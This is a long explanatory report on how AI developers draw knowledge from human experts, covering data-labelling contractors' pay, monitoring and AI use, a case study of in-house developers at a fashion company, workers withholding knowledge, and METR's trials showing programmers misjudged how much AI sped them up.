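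Fear of replacement gives an individual contractor little reason to withhold knowledge. If 10,000 lawyers supply similar rubrics, one who leaves out the best criteria barely delays the automation of legal work, and shares any benefit with all other lawyers while bearing the risk of losing the project alone. Withholding would make sense if a whole profession agreed to do it, but confidentiality clauses make that difficult. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, told Dzieza that workers may need organisations resembling unions to stop companies from making them compete against one another. He was concerned with the price of the data, but such an organisation could also control the data's quality.

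A more immediate weakness of hourly pay is that, unlike a bonus for passing hidden checks, it pays a lawyer the same rate for a careful rubric as for a poor one, at least until a reviewer notices. The main reward for good work is probably being hired for the next project.

### Time limits, secrecy and sudden endings

Nearly all the workers Dzieza interviewed said that requirements rose, the time allowed for each task shrank and pay fell. In one case, a project to tag Instagram videos for Meta ended in November 2025, and thousands of workers received an invitation to a new project that turned out to be the same job at $16 an hour instead of $21. According to the trade site AI Productivity, Mercor justified the cut by saying the new project offered steadier work and let people work more hours each week.

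Victoria told Bianet that her project's client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and that she received no pay for tasks that ran over. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, based on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors, also describes reduced pay for tasks that took too long.

One retail expert in Dzieza's feature saw the target time for a task fall from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. If the work still took eight hours and the company paid for only three and a half, the expert would earn 44% of the advertised hourly rate. The easiest way to earn the full rate again would be to check the work less.

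Tight time limits also distort the information that companies use to set them. Chris, a television producer, began switching off Mercor's time-tracking software while he read instructions. If he ran over the target, he stopped the clock and kept working for free, so his recorded times were too short. If enough people do the same, managers will conclude from the records that the limit is generous. Chris had also seen people write on Slack that a difficult task had taken them too long, and the next day they were gone. He could not know why they had left, but contractors who conclude that they were removed for speaking up will stop reporting that a task needs more time.

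Contractors usually don't know which developer they are working for. Managers refer to "the client", and projects have code names. If contractors find out, their contracts forbid them from telling anyone, even colleagues. This secrecy is understandable, because a list of the tasks a model fails would help the developer's competitors. But it means a doctor has to guess whether a model's answer is for patients, nurses or specialists, and a good answer for one group could be a poor one for another. Asking does not always help. Victoria said team leaders rarely answered questions about faulty tasks or changing guidelines, and Chris recalled managers responding with a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and advice to use his judgement.

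Mercor's projects use monitoring software called Insightful, which records what contractors do on their computers. Chris said he could lose pay for time the software classed as unproductive. Companies say they need it to count hours accurately and to catch people who use AI to do the work. Bianet reports that several class actions followed a security breach in which outsiders obtained recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots of Mercor contractors' computers.

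Projects can also end without warning. Ruth Fowler, a television writer, was hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026 (Longreads, 2026). Fowler's essay, *I Work in Hollywood*, describes a project that was supposed to last two months at 20 hours a week but lasted two weeks at about 10. Deniz, a consultant who had worked for the Russian company Yandex for two years, told Bianet that his whole team of 30 was let go by email.

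Mercor says it gives as much notice as it can and that contractors choose when and how much to work. A spokesperson told Dzieza that many complaints came from people who expected project work to resemble a full-time job. The data companies also have limited information about what developers will order next. A developer buys a batch of chemistry questions, waits to see whether they improve the model, and then orders more, changes the specification or goes elsewhere. A senior employee at one data company told Dzieza that this is why suppliers avoid making promises to workers.

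Outlier's terms, which Posada examined, allow the company to suspend payment during an investigation and to close an account immediately, without notice, for any reason. Posada says the wording about closing accounts matches the 2021 terms of Remotasks, an older Scale AI platform for cheaper labelling work.

Courts are considering whether these contractors are really employees. In California, Scale AI and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses, but denied breaking the law. A judge gave preliminary approval but had not ruled on final approval by November 17, 2026, according to Infobae. In Texas, the plaintiffs in White v. Mercor allege that the company sets contractors' rates, controls their hours, watches their screens and deducted hours before paying them. Mercor asked the court to send the dispute to individual arbitration. The court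 ruled on that request on November 12, but the ruling had not been published by November 16.

### Credentials and skill at writing criteria

Data companies select people mainly for their credentials and experience. A listing for civil rights attorneys on the careers site Tallo required a law degree, active admission to the bar and at least three years of full-time public-interest work. The job was to design multi-step tasks that would challenge AI systems and to refine the criteria for marking them. Those qualifications don't show that a lawyer can do this, because designing and marking tasks is a different skill from practising law, and some of what a good lawyer knows is hard to put into words.

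Some recruiters do test for this skill. One advertisement sought experts in the humour of North American teenagers who could explain jokes in clear, logical language. Mercor asked creative professionals to flag work that was technically competent but that no client would accept, which requires them to say what is missing. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. That suggests that many people apply, but without results for the people it rejected, it is weak evidence that the AI interview picks out the best writers of criteria.

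Experts can also misjudge how hard a question is. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who works for Surge AI, writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then sees ChatGPT answer them in half an hour. The mistake does little harm because he tests the problem on a model and finds out immediately. A lawyer who forgets the criterion about unpaid rent doesn't find out this way, because the model's answers look fine by the lawyer's own rubric.

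Usually a second contractor checks the rubric, though reviewers may work under the same time limits. A stronger test would be to have two lawyers independently write rubrics for the same request, then mark the same ten answers with both. If the rankings differed, either at least one rubric would be missing something or the lawyers would disagree about what good advice is. This would double the cost of writing rubrics, the most expensive step. No data company is publicly known to have reported how often its experts' independently written rubrics agree.

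### Contractors who hand the work to AI

Data companies sell verified human expertise, so they forbid contractors from using AI to produce it. Models trained on the output of other models can gradually get worse, which researchers call model collapse. If a chatbot writes the rubric for a task that models fail, it is also likely to build its own mistake into the criteria.

Researchers have measured AI use mainly among crowdworkers, who do short tasks on open platforms. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to write text. In 2025, 34% of participants on Prolific reported using them to answer open-ended questions. Both figures appear in the survey *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026). The 2025 figure is self-reported, so it is probably low. If one in five users denied using the models,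 the real share would be 42.5%.

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers instead of workers. Of the 100 respondents who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen answers they believed AI had written, including 60% of those with more than five years' experience. These are shares of researchers, so they do not show what share of answers came from AI. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of it, though nobody had asked them not to.

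None of these studies covers hired professionals, who earn more and have more to lose if a company catches them using AI. They also spend hours on each task, which makes AI more tempting. The retail expert whose target time fell to three and a half hours told Dzieza about turning off the monitoring software and asking Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a request that neither could answer. The expert then asked another chatbot to check whether the text sounded like AI and, if so, make it sound more human. Employees of data companies described screening out AI-generated work as a constant battle. Some professionals clearly do use AI for this work, but the companies have not published how many.

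AI can influence contractors' answers even when they don't copy from it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), researchers showed some of 410 crowdworkers a model's suggested labels for subjective questions. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster, and people adopted so many of them that the overall pattern of labels moved towards the model's. Models tested against those labels scored much higher, with increases of up to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1 for some labels. A developer who tests a model against answers from experts who have consulted a similar model will overestimate it in the same way.

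Detecting AI-written submissions is unreliable. The researchers in Velutharambath's survey relied mostly on an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, and 28 of the 44 mentioned each signal. But a professional may write fluently and work fast without any help. A hypothetical detector that wrongly flags 5% of human submissions and catches 80% of AI-written ones would still miss the other 20%.

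| Share of 1,000 submissions that AI wrote | AI submissions flagged | Human submissions flagged | Share of flagged submissions that people wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 272 | 33 | 11% |
| 5% | 40 | 47.5 | 54% |

The second row might describe well-paid doctors who hardly ever cheat. More than half of the submissions the company flagged would be honest. A false flag can have severe consequences, because some platforms withhold pay when they suspect cheating. On the review site Trustpilot, one worker who denied cheating alleged that a company had closed their account over the accusations and left $3,000 of work unpaid. Readers cannot tell from the review who was right.

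For *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of posts about well-being, researchers told participants not to use AI, blocked AI agents that operate a web browser, flagged anyone who copied the text of a post, and discarded the flagged judgements. The copying check catches someone who pastes a post into a chatbot, but not someone who photographs the screen with a phone.

It is hard to tell how well such measures work. Of the 44 researchers who had seen AI-written answers, 31 had taken precautions, most often a warning. The 44 exclude any researcher whose precautions worked completely, so this figure doesn't show how often precautions fail. Velutharambath and colleagues also point out that a warning may give people the idea of using AI. Earlier experiments found that restrictions reduce AI use without eliminating it.

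### Gamed scores and deliberate withholding

The interviews contain better evidence that people manipulated their recorded time than that they manipulated quality scores. Chris's unpaid hours and the retail expert's disguised prompts both made work appear to meet a standard it did not meet. Neither person intended to give the developer a wrong answer, and Chris's unpaid work may even have improved the data.

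Stumpers allow a more harmful kind of gaming. The contractor writes the request, the ideal answer and the criteria, and so largely decides whether the model has failed. Someone who can't find a real weakness could write an ambiguous question, or insist on a debatable answer and mark the model wrong for giving another. The pressure to do so grows as models improve because, as the linguist found, real failures become rarer. A second expert who answers the question without seeing the answer key would catch many such cases. None of Dzieza's interviewees described gaming stumpers this way, and no published figures show how common it is.

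There is also no good evidence that professionals deliberately withhold knowledge or give bad answers to protect their jobs. The nearest example is an anonymous commenter on the technology forum Slashdot who claimed to post bad code online, mostly for fun, because AI might learn from it. The posting was unpaid and public, and nobody can verify the claim. The contractors who spoke to Dzieza and Bianet were often angry, and their pseudonyms gave them some freedom to admit to sabotage, but they described struggling to do the work properly in the time allowed.

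Deliberate withholding is harder to detect than carelessness, so a lack of evidence for it is a weaker sign that it isn't happening. A spammer leaves traces, such as a three-hour task finished in ten minutes, but a lawyer who deliberately leaves a criterion out of a rubric produces the same document as one who forgot it.

The data also doesn't record the people who refuse or leave the work. Katya applied for a job at a coffee shop when the pay dropped to $16 an hour, and Victoria left after a little over two months. Many professionals who object to AI, or who are too busy with clients, presumably never apply. The rubrics therefore come from people with particular reasons to accept the work, and checks on individual contractors cannot detect this selection effect.

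## How a company's AI developers drew knowledge from its own experts

Data companies can pay freelance professionals for what they know. When a company builds AI tools for its own use, the developers and the experts are colleagues in different departments, and the developers often have no power to make the experts help. *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, by the Stanford researchers Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran, follows one such team from October 2019 to December 2023 at a large New York fashion company given the pseudonym Weave. One of the researchers joined the AI team as an observer, sat in on weekly meetings, read the team's Slack channels, went along on visits and interviewed experts without the developers present.

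The researchers compare two projects by the same developers. The first was a tool for allocators, the employees who decide how many units of each product go to each of about 180 North American stores. The second was a tool to help those stores plan staff shifts, so as to sell as much as possible for the payroll cost. The first tool spread through the company, but the second failed and executives scrapped it.

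The staffing project came second, so the developers had already practised their methods on the allocators. (The paper's text gives the project's start as July 2021, but the list of observations begins a year later.) Narayanan and colleagues therefore look for the explanation in how Weave had organised the two kinds of work. They name three conditions that helped the developers in one project and were missing in the other.

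### Who decides

The first condition, jurisdictional clarity, means that it is settled who makes the decisions in a task, as it was for allocation. The head of supply chain introduced the developers to the head of allocators, who managed all ten allocators and emailed them to offer interview times. Neither boss tried to answer for the allocators, and the head of supply chain didn't know which software they used.

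For staffing, the developers started with the retail finance managers, who worked in the same office and tracked payroll costs. The finance managers had noticed that stores with similar sales spent different amounts on staff, and suspected that some store managers lacked skill. But the finance managers had no authority over store managers and could not introduce the developers to them. The developers had to go through a regional manager, then a district manager, then the store manager, and start again for the next region. They picked nine stores and reached the managers of five.

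They then found that three groups had a say in scheduling. Finance managers wanted payroll to stay under a set share of sales, while district managers wanted staff numbers to follow the expected number of visitors. Store managers cared most about keeping their experienced full-time staff happy. If a data company hired one person from each group to write a rubric for a good schedule, it would get three rubrics that rewarded different schedules.

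### How much the task matters to the expert

The second condition is task centrality, or how central the task is to the experts' work. Allocators spent most of the week allocating, and they kept asking the developers how the project was going and suggesting what the tool should do.

Store managers made schedules once a week, alongside hiring, complaints, window displays and reports. When the developers visited a store in Los Angeles, they waited nearly half an hour and then met only an assistant manager, because the store manager was busy changing the window display. Other managers agreed to single interviews and brief visits without much enthusiasm. The managers had little motivation or opportunity to help the developers, and nobody had yet found out how much they knew.

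### Whether experts work alike

The researchers call the third condition task enactment homogeneity, meaning that different experts do the task in similar ways. The allocators handled different products but described the same steps and the same complaints. One developer said that talking to one of them was like talking to another, so the team could focus on the few who explained things best.

Store managers' practices varied with the store. The smallest stores had as few as two people working at a time, while the largest employed more than seventy. Some stores served many traders who bought discounted goods in bulk and needed little help. Experienced managers could negotiate extra hours. Five interviews are few for so much variety. If a fifth of all store managers shared a practice, a random sample of five would include none of them about a third of the time.

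### Knowledge that experts cannot put into words

Experts may be unable to explain their decisions even when they have the time and are willing to try. When a developer asked an allocator how he decided to override the system's recommendation, he said it was hard to explain, "a feeling you get after doing this for a while".

The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, meaning that a person uses it but cannot easily put it into words. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but could not write instructions that would let a stranger do it.

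AI researchers had trouble getting knowledge from experts in the 1980s, when they were building expert systems, programs that *What Makes An Expert?* (2024) describes as attempts to emulate human decision-making and reasoning. A medical system might contain hundreds of rules such as "if the patient has these signs, suspect this infection", and someone had to get those rules from a doctor. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who led much of this work, called that step the bottleneck.

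Interviews tended to produce the textbook version of a job, so the builders of expert systems borrowed other methods from psychology. They watched experts at work and asked them to think aloud while solving a problem, since people report their thoughts more accurately at the time than afterwards, when they fill gaps with plausible reasons. Thinking aloud works less well for a skill so practised that the expert no longer pays attention to it. A third method was to go back over past cases. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues asked fire commanders about difficult fires they had fought, including what they had noticed at each step and what a beginner would have missed. Fischhoff's advice to ask about individual cases before overall figures rests on a similar idea.

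At Weave, a district manager told the developers that store managers entered the week's sales target into a finance spreadsheet and then scheduled no more hours than it allowed. By watching store managers, the developers found that some did not do this. One admitted that she entered a random number and adjusted it until payroll came to the required 5% of sales. Another pointed to a week in which she had scheduled 2,116 hours against a maximum of 1,814, 17% over. An AI trained on the spreadsheets would have learned a rule that these managers did not follow.

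The observer also had to both watch and ask to learn why senior staff always got 40 hours a week, although their contracts allowed as few as 30. He noticed the pattern on one visit, and the manager explained only when asked that cutting their hours would create tension.

Experts can also claim that their knowledge is tacit as an excuse for not sharing it. Narayanan and colleagues cite earlier research, including Diana Forsythe's 1993 study of people who built expert systems, on experts who may hide what they know because they fear losing power or being replaced. When an expert says "it's hard to explain," a developer cannot easily tell whether the expert is unable or unwilling to explain it.

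### A better forecast and fewer allocators

The developers never got the allocator's feeling into words, and the study describes no attempt to build it into the tool. Their useful finding was that all the allocators distrusted the sales forecasts, which came from a weighted average of past sales. The developers replaced the average with a neural network, tested it against historical sales and left the allocators' screen unchanged. In a trial with a few allocators in the summer of 2021, they measured better allocation decisions, and by early 2022 every allocator had the tool. Part of the allocators' skill had probably been correcting bad forecasts, and the developers didn't need that part explained once the forecasts improved.

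On the staffing project, the developers still had several competing ideas after nearly a year. They chose the finance team's idea, largely because that team had been the most involved. The tool sorted stores by past payroll performance so that finance managers could set better limits. The developers had doubts from the start because they had seen that store managers didn't schedule by such limits. In a trial at twenty stores, nothing changed, and Weave dropped the tool in November 2023.

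The allocators' cooperation is surprising, because earlier research suggests that experts guard the core of their work most closely. Narayanan and colleagues propose that experts help when they expect a tool to improve their main task, and see a tool for a minor task as a waste of time. The allocators' boss had also instructed them to help. One allocator told the developers that Weave would no longer need allocators if it had perfect forecasts, which it didn't. The researchers note in a footnote that the number of allocators had roughly halved by December 2023. This matters for anyone planning a second project at the same company, because the next group of experts will know what happened to the first.

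### Evidence from one company

All three conditions held in one project and none in the other, so comparing the projects cannot show which condition mattered most. The projects also differed in other ways.

| | Allocation | Staffing |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with a say in the task | 1 | 3 |
| Place of the task among the expert's duties | first of 4 | eighth of 11 |
| How experts do the task | much alike | differently from store to store |
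| Number of experts | 10 | about 180 |
| What the tool did | improved a forecast that the experts used | helped another department limit their spending |

The difference in the last row could by itself explain why store managers ignored the staffing tool, so good access to experts might not have changed that. Studying a project in which the experts cared about a task but did it in many different ways would help separate the effects of the conditions. The researchers saw the same team's efforts vary on other projects, but this paper covers only these two, which they chose for their contrast.

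Two other studies make it less likely that Weave was an unusual case. *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, a two-year study by van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, followed developers of a hiring tool at another large organisation. The developers set out to remove experts from the process but ended up combining the experts' knowledge with the AI's. Feng, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) studied experts and programmers who build software together, and traced friction to contested expectations and conflicting priorities, much as in Weave's staffing project. Neither study tests the three conditions.

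### Employees asked to record their own work

The allocators talked to developers in 2020, before most employees had thought about AI learning their jobs. Tangermann reports in *Chinese Workers Horrified as Bosses Direct Them to Train Their AI Replacements* that by 2026, some Chinese workers had told MIT Technology Review that their bosses wanted them to document their workflows so that AI agents could take over some of the tasks. A program called Colleague Skill, which began as a joke, turned a coworker's chat history into a manual for that person's job.

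Within days, the AI product manager Deng Xiaoxian had built a counter-tool called "anti-distillation skill", China Services Info's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* reports. It rewrites a work document to turn the core insights into what Caixin Global's *When Employees Leave Their AI Clones Carry On Working* (2026) calls "correct but useless nonsense", while the employee keeps the real version. The tool drew over 4 million views, but that figure doesn't show how many people used it. Nobody has published a count of doctored documents, which are as hard to spot as a rubric that deliberately omits a criterion.

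Meta tried to learn from its staff by recording their work instead of asking them about it. In April 2026 it told employees that it would collect their keystrokes and mouse movements to teach AI models how people use computers. *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Mathur, 2026) reports that more than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme. In June, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for exemptions, according to *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* (Reuters, 2026). Meta later suspended the programme after an engineer found that people across the company could see the data, including private conversations.

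Recording people at work shows what they do, which can differ from what they say they do, but it misses their reasons. At Weave, a recording would have shown an allocator changing a number, but not the marketing campaign that was his reason for changing it. Letting people pause the recording also biases the sample, because the missing half-hours are the ones they chose to hide.

Surveys suggest that withholding is common. In one by the consultancy Adaptavist, 35% of 4,000 knowledge workers in four countries said they were holding back knowledge for fear that AI would replace them, according to Black Enterprise's *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement* (2026). Because the figure is self-reported, respondents may have counted anything from a vague handover note to a deliberate lie as holding back knowledge.

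Firmer evidence comes from an experiment by Cullen, Li and Li (2025), reported in *Labor as Capital*. They showed US workers a video about what AI can do at work, and for half of them the video added that companies can train such systems on records of employees' behaviour. In the first version, with 1,039 people, those who heard this said they would be more likely to refuse monitoring and withhold documentation. In a later version, summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, 41% of the workers who learned about the training refused a $10 bonus for letting their past survey answers be used, against 25% of the rest. Survey answers are not professional expertise, but many participants earn extra income from surveys, so an AI that answers surveys would compete with them directly.

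Cullen and colleagues also use a mathematical model to explain why withholding knowledge can be rational. The knowledge a worker reveals trains an AI that the company can fall back on, which weakens the worker's position in the next pay negotiation. If enough workers hold back, even the company can end up worse off than if it had promised not to train on their data.

Seventy per cent of the workers who saw the training video and answered questions about remedies wanted the right to sell their own data. Under the model, that right could be worth less than they hope. Suppose two allocators have interchangeable records, and either set would let the company build a tool worth $100,000. If they sell separately, the company can do without either one's records, and in the model's extreme case it pays nothing. If they sell only as a pair and bargain on equal terms with the company, they get $50,000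 between them. Weave's allocators were close to interchangeable, as are contractors who supply similar rubrics, so a single allocator's refusal to talk would not have protected anyone.

Companies could also reward employees for the knowledge they share. Cullen has registered a trial, *Creating AI Coworkers*, at a large consulting firm whose employees can train AI agents on their own knowledge. A randomly chosen half of them get recognition and promotion opportunities for the agents they create. The trial runs until July 2027.

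## Programmers who misjudged how much AI helped them

Contractors who stop the clock and employees who doctor their manuals know that their reports are inaccurate. Honest mistakes are harder to catch because nothing in the person's behaviour looks suspicious. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found a clear example in 2025 when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers.

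AI companies employ programmers to build their models, so a tool that makes programmers much faster could lead to the next model sooner. The easiest way to find out how much faster programmers have become is to ask them.

### Sixteen developers and a coin toss

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 experienced programmers who contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. They had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each programmer listed real jobs their project needed, such as bug fixes or new features, and METR paid them $150 an hour to do the work. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

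For each task, the developer first estimated how long it would take with AI and how long without. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025. The coin toss was needed because programmers normally save AI for the tasks it suits, so comparing their ordinary work with and without it would not separate the effect of the tool from the choice of task.

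| Source of the estimate | Change in working time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, in advance | 39% less |
| 54 machine learning experts, in advance | 38% less |
| The developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| The developers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, and the developers believed afterward that it had taken about 80.

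The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39% more time, so it barely excludes no effect. It widens somewhat if the calculation accounts for chance in which 16 people took part. The evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect is stronger than the evidence for the slowdown, because the 20% saving they believed in is 22 percentage points from the nearest end of the interval.

Most of the experts had a small financial reason to be accurate. Becker and colleagues offered them up to $50 and paid less the further a guess was from the result. The payment fell slowly enough that someone who predicted a 38% saving would still have earned about $20.

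### Good timekeepers, poor judges of the alternative

The developers timed their own work, so the measured slowdown also rests on self-reports. Becker and colleagues checked these against screen recordings. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured from the videos and 24% when measured from the developers' own times. The developers could accurately report how long a task took, but they misjudged how AI had changed that time. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so no developer could compare the two directly.

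They were also good at judging tasks relative to one another. Their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, where 1 is a perfect match). AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank. An employer could therefore learn something from asking programmers where AI helps most, even though these programmers badly overestimated how much it helped.

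Developers can also misreport their past use of AI. The one developer who reported more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor appeared to work about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that lack of practice might explain the study's overall slowdown. After publication, a second developer told the researchers that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed this developer down, and moving their tasks into the experienced group reduced that group's estimated speedup to roughly zero.

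### Why lost time is hard to notice

When an AI model writes a function in one minute that would have taken a developer half an hour, the developer sees the time saved all at once, while the time spent rewording prompts, waiting, and reading and repairing the result comes in small pieces.

The recordings fit this explanation. Becker and colleagues had labellers mark what the developers were doing to within about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output, and they were idle somewhat more often. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time and waiting about 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid every change and solved it by hand.

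Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor, so they evidently got some benefit from it. A person who finishes a task less tired may well remember it as shorter. The researchers did not directly test these explanations of the mistaken beliefs. They examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers' over-optimism, their familiarity with the code, the size of the projects, the AI's unreliability, and unwritten knowledge about the projects. The allocators also had this last problem. One developer knew that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case involving older versions, but the model did not have that information.

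Over-optimism about AI could worsen the slowdown as well as hide it. The developers were free to work without AI whenever it was slower, so an accurate sense of its speed would have let them avoid the slowdown.

Pressure at work can add to the distortion. Gupta (2026), in *AI Coding Tools Speed Up Work But Fuel 'Performative Productivity' Crisis*, reports on a survey of more than 1,500 software practitioners by Atlassian, which sells software to them. 87% of developers said AI helped them deliver work faster, but 49% said they spent four or more hours a week reviewing AI output, correcting prompts and doing similar work. 41% said they sometimes used AI more than necessary because they felt it was expected. The share who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% in 2025 to 25% in 2026. AI tools improved a great deal in that year, so the answers must partly reflect something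 other than the quality of the tools, such as a change in what developers count as a saving or in who answered.

### Developers who refused to work without AI

In August 2025, METR began a larger trial in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR used the same method but cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results and gives reasons not to trust them.

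| Developers | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| New developers, late 2025 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so on these figures alone AI might have made no difference. But the random assignment covers only developers who agree to it and tasks they submit. A growing share of developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

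This is a selection effect, and it can be large. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. The developer submits only the seven, so the trial measures a saving of 10%. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts the work from 10 hours to 6.9, a saving of 31%. Collecting more tasks from this developer would not help, because the tasks where AI helps most would still be missing.

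The argument depends on the withheld tasks being the ones where AI helps most. Developers withheld them because they expected AI to help a lot, and the first trial had shown that such expectations were far too high. But it had also shown that developers ranked tasks correctly, and the later data support this. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of those data, estimated that AI saved 12% on tasks where the developer had expected it to save at least an hour, against 5% on the rest. The gains on the withheld tasks were probably larger than on other tasks, but smaller than the developers expected.

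TFD estimated a time saving of 6% for the whole sample and 25% for the developer who gained most. If half of the tasks and developers were missing and these resembled the top of the observed range, the overall saving would be about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to lean towards a high figure, but 20% is not an upper limit, because the missing tasks could include some with far larger savings than any submitted, such as a task that AI cuts from 20 hours to two.

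The timekeeping that had worked in the first trial also began to fail. Programmers now use agents, AI systems that carry out whole tasks on their own, and many do something else while the agent works. A developer who supervises two agents for an hour and records an hour for each reports two hours of work instead of one, which makes AI look half as fast as it was. The data on tasks that had to be done without AI also had gaps, and one developer completed none of those tasks.

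METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound and that the lower pay had added to the refusals, though it thought higher expectations of AI were the main cause. It is considering shorter, more intensive trials with better pay, and trials in which everyone gets the same fixed task. It could also randomly assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but those who value AI most would be even less willing to take part.

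AI tools have improved a lot since the first trial. Epoch AI, a research group, had AI models estimate how long each change to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, would take an engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the core contributors' working days contained changes estimated to take more than 24 hours in total, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that by November 2026, METR attributed most of a near doubling in the pace of Anthropic's progress to AI. The slowdown of early 2025 is no guide to today's tools, but it still shows that experienced people can use a tool for weeks, have no reason to lie about it, and be wrong even about whether it saves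 them time.

### Faster work and more valuable work

Even an accurate answer about speed can mislead, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Suppose the website takes four hours of a 40-hour week, and the other 36 hours go on the usual work at the usual pace. Doing the same week's work without AI would take 36 + 120 hours, so

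gain in speed = (36 + 120) / 40 = 3.9 times

Now suppose that the website is worth about as much to the academic as six hours of the usual work. Then

gain in value = (36 + 6) / 40 = 1.05 times

The academic could truthfully report working almost four times as fast, although the week was only 5% more valuable.

"Uplift", the usual word for how much more people produce with AI than without it, can refer to either figure. METR (2026) distinguishes three definitions using the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four code changes, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a code change but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and now produces four documents and eight code changes.

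| Definition of uplift | Question it answers | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| On old tasks | How much faster could the engineer do the old day's work? | 8 hours / 6 hours | +33% |
| In value | How much more is the new day's work worth? | √(4 × 8) / √(4 × 4) | +41% |
| On new tasks | How much longer would the new day's work take without AI? | 12 hours / 8 hours | +50% |

The value row assumes that a day's value is the square root of (documents × code changes), so each extra code change adds less value if the number of documents stays the same. The three figures are close here because AI only doubled the speed of one task. If a code change took five hours by hand and one hour with AI, the figures would be 67%, 124% and 200%.

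The order in the table holds in theory when people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI speeds up each task. The 2025 trial gives good reason to doubt that they know this, so in practice the order could reverse.

METR uses "Cadillac task" to mean work that people do only because AI has made it easy. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) describe how one of them began building personal apps once a model could produce a working one at the first attempt. Months of work now took minutes, which felt like a huge gain. But he had built almost no apps before, which they take as evidence that the apps were worth little compared with the effort of building them. His not building them shows only that each app was worth less than the effort it used to take. If an app is worth 50 hours of effort, it isn't worth building when it takes 60 hours, but building it in one hour is a large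 gain.

The time a programmer saves with AI can also be lost later in development. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 companies and found that AI coding assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but software output did not rise to match. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, where colleagues check a change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer, and more changes needed revision. A programmer at such a company could be right that AI sped up their own coding but unaware that it took up more of a colleague's time.

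### Asking about value

In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers, how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answers to three questions about value were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. One of these questions asked how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and another asked how many copies of the respondent, without AI, their team would need as a replacement.

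The lower figures for value are what we would expect from the website example, and asking about value is probably an improvement. But respondents still had to imagine a month that never happened, and their answers were not very consistent. METR worded two of the value questions so that they should give the same result, but the results differed markedly. About two-thirds of respondents gave at least one answer that METR's checks flagged as doubtful, most often working hours that added up to an impossible total. However, METR found only 10 of the original 359 sets of answers bad enough to remove.

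METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions.

| What METR concluded | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Public work showed that the claim was too high | 2 |
| The claims did not fit what METR knew of AI agents | 2 |
| Agents were doing a lot of work, but the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value | 1 |
| Too little information to judge | 2 |

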